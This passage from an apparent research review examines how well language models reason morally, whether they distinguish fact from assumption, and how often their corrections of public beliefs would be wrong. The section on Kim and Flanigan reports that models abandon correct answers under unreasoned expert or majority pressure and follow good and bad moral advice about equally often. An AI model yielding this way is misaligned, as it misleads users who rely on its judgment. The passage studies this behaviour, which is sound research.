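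Few other studies test this. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral abilities from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 52 compared the model's verdict with a reference answer, 23 tested whether the model could pick out the morally relevant facts, and only 3 tested whether it could tell that it needed more information.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, published in June 2026, is more optimistic, and one of its two authors, Seth Lazar, also worked on both of the more sceptical papers. It revisits a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good answer should make. Models had previously scored only moderately well against these lists. In the new study, the models wrote their own lists. Those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points and included many points that the philosophers had left out.

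In a comparison of 11 models' lists with the philosophers', criteria about separating fact from assumption appeared 371 times only on the models' lists and 55 times only on the philosophers'. A model that reliably looked for assumptions would be well placed to notice when a popular verdict rests on a false one, but listing this criterion is much easier than applying it.

The paper also argues that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. Rewriting 44% of the criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of that increase must come from easier marking. GPT-5.4, one of the models in the study, proposed the rewrites, and another model reviewed them. After the change, GPT-5.4 scored 89.9 and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0. The revised test is probably too easy to tell them apart, since they seem unlikely to be equally good at moral reasoning.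 The claim that models know which considerations matter looks well supported for neatly written dilemmas, and it doesn't contradict what Kilov and colleagues found with messier cases.

### Giving way to experts and majorities

A model that disagrees with the majority because it has the facts right should presumably keep its answer when told what the majority thinks. It should also change its answer if it was wrong. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, measured both with nine models and 972,000 answers. The models answered a two-option question, then answered it again after being told, without reasons, that experts or most people preferred one of the options.

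On factual questions, the models abandoned a right answer 31.8% of the time after a misleading message and corrected a wrong answer 40.2% of the time after a helpful one. Stronger models were better at telling the two kinds of message apart. GPT-4o, for example, gave up only 6.4% of its right answers but corrected 20.9% of its wrong ones. Kim and Flanigan divide each model's correction rate by its abandonment rate, and this ratio averaged 1.58 on factual questions. On moral questions it averaged 1.04, so the models followed good and bad advice about equally often.

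The factual result is useful, but the moral one may mean very little. Before anyone put pressure on them, the models chose the "correct" moral answer only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Even GPT-4o got 48.6%. If the answer key is unrelated to a model's judgments, the model can't distinguish helpful messages from misleading ones, and we would expect a ratio near 1. The two-option format may have confused the models, or they may have disagreed with the key. A better experiment would start with moral questions that the models usually get right.

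Simple instructions didn't make the models better at telling good moral advice from bad. When Kim and Flanigan told them to judge independently of other people's opinions, the models yielded less than half as often, but they resisted good advice as well as bad. Asking them to reason step by step made them yield more often, on factual questions as well as moral ones.

Researchers running the four-cell test should therefore be careful how they word the false premise. "Most people believe the risk is 30%" includes both a figure to reason from and the majority's opinion. If the model then condemns the practice, it may be deferring to the majority. "In this country the risk is 30%" is better because it leaves out what most people believe. Comparing the model's verdicts under the two wordings would show how much of the change is due to deference.

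### When the model's correction is wrong

So far the model has had the right figure. Nature Asia reports that in the study of 24 models, the newer ones correctly judged 91.1% of true statements and 91.5% of false ones, compared with 84.8% and 71.5% for older models. The results are from 2025, and the best current models probably do better on such questions. But the statements had clear answers, and a claim such as "this ban prevents injuries" is often harder to check.

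A model with 91% accuracy can still be wrong in many of its corrections of the public, because most things that people believe are true. Suppose that 100 factual beliefs lie behind popular verdicts, and that 80 are true and 20 are false. A model with these error rates would reject about 18 of the false beliefs and 7 of the true ones, so about 28% of its corrections would be wrong. If 95 of the beliefs were true, it would reject about 8 or 9 true ones and 4 or 5 false ones, and most of its corrections would be wrong. In this second case, even a model with 98% accuracy would be wrong in about 28% of its corrections.

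This calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the public's. The model learned from what people write, so it may share many of their mistakes and miss more false beliefs than the calculation suggests. A wrong correction also doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict, since the model's figure may fall on the same side of the public's threshold as the true one.

The four-cell test can't by itself detect a wrong correction, because the researcher decides which premise counts as true. If the researcher takes the figure from the model, a model that has invented a statistic will look better informed than the public. The figure should come from independently checked evidence, and the accident records or medical trials behind it usually make such a check possible.

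### The cells that remain empty

The table shows what each study contributes to the test. None of them has both the public and a model judge a false and a true version of the same factual premise.

| Study | Public, false premise | Public, true premise | Model, false premise | Model, true premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information experiments on immigration | Filled | Filled | Empty | Empty |
| Suzgun and colleagues; Nguyen and Salim | Empty | Empty | Reports of false beliefs, no verdict | Reports of true beliefs, no verdict |
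| Choi and colleagues | Belief and sharing, no moral verdict | Empty | Model imitates the public, no moral verdict | Empty |
| Park and colleagues | Attitudes, no premise corrected | Empty | Model imitates the public, no premise corrected | Empty |
| Sauter and Schirmer | Original dilemma | Altered dilemma | Original dilemma | Altered dilemma |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Empty | Empty | Empty | Verdicts on reworded cases |
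| Kilov and colleagues | Empty | Judgments of one version | Empty | Judgments of one version |
| *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* | Empty | Philosophers' lists | Empty | Models' lists and answers |
| Kim and Flanigan | Empty | Empty | Empty | Verdicts with and without pressure |

(Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas have no false premise, so their entries show only where the two versions would go.)

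Nobody has properly measured the model's verdict when it is given the public's false premise. Without that measurement, we can't distinguish the model in Example A, which uses the fact, from the one that condemns the practice 35% of the time whatever the risk.

Existing data could help fill this gap. Grigorieff and colleagues recorded the views of Americans who kept their mistaken beliefs about immigrants and of others who saw the official figures. A researcher could give a model each set of figures separately and ask it the same questions about immigration policy. Seeing the official figures hardly changed people's policy views in that experiment, so the result would probably look more like Example B. A result closer to Example A would require a topic on which correcting people's factual beliefs changes their verdicts, and the research on spanking might provide one.

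The test also needs a large sample of the public. With 1,000 people in the informed group, chance can move a figure of 40% by about 3 points in either direction. That is just precise enough to detect the 5-point difference in Example A, if the wording of the question doesn't shift the model's answers by more than that. A hundred people would be enough to detect the difference in Example B.
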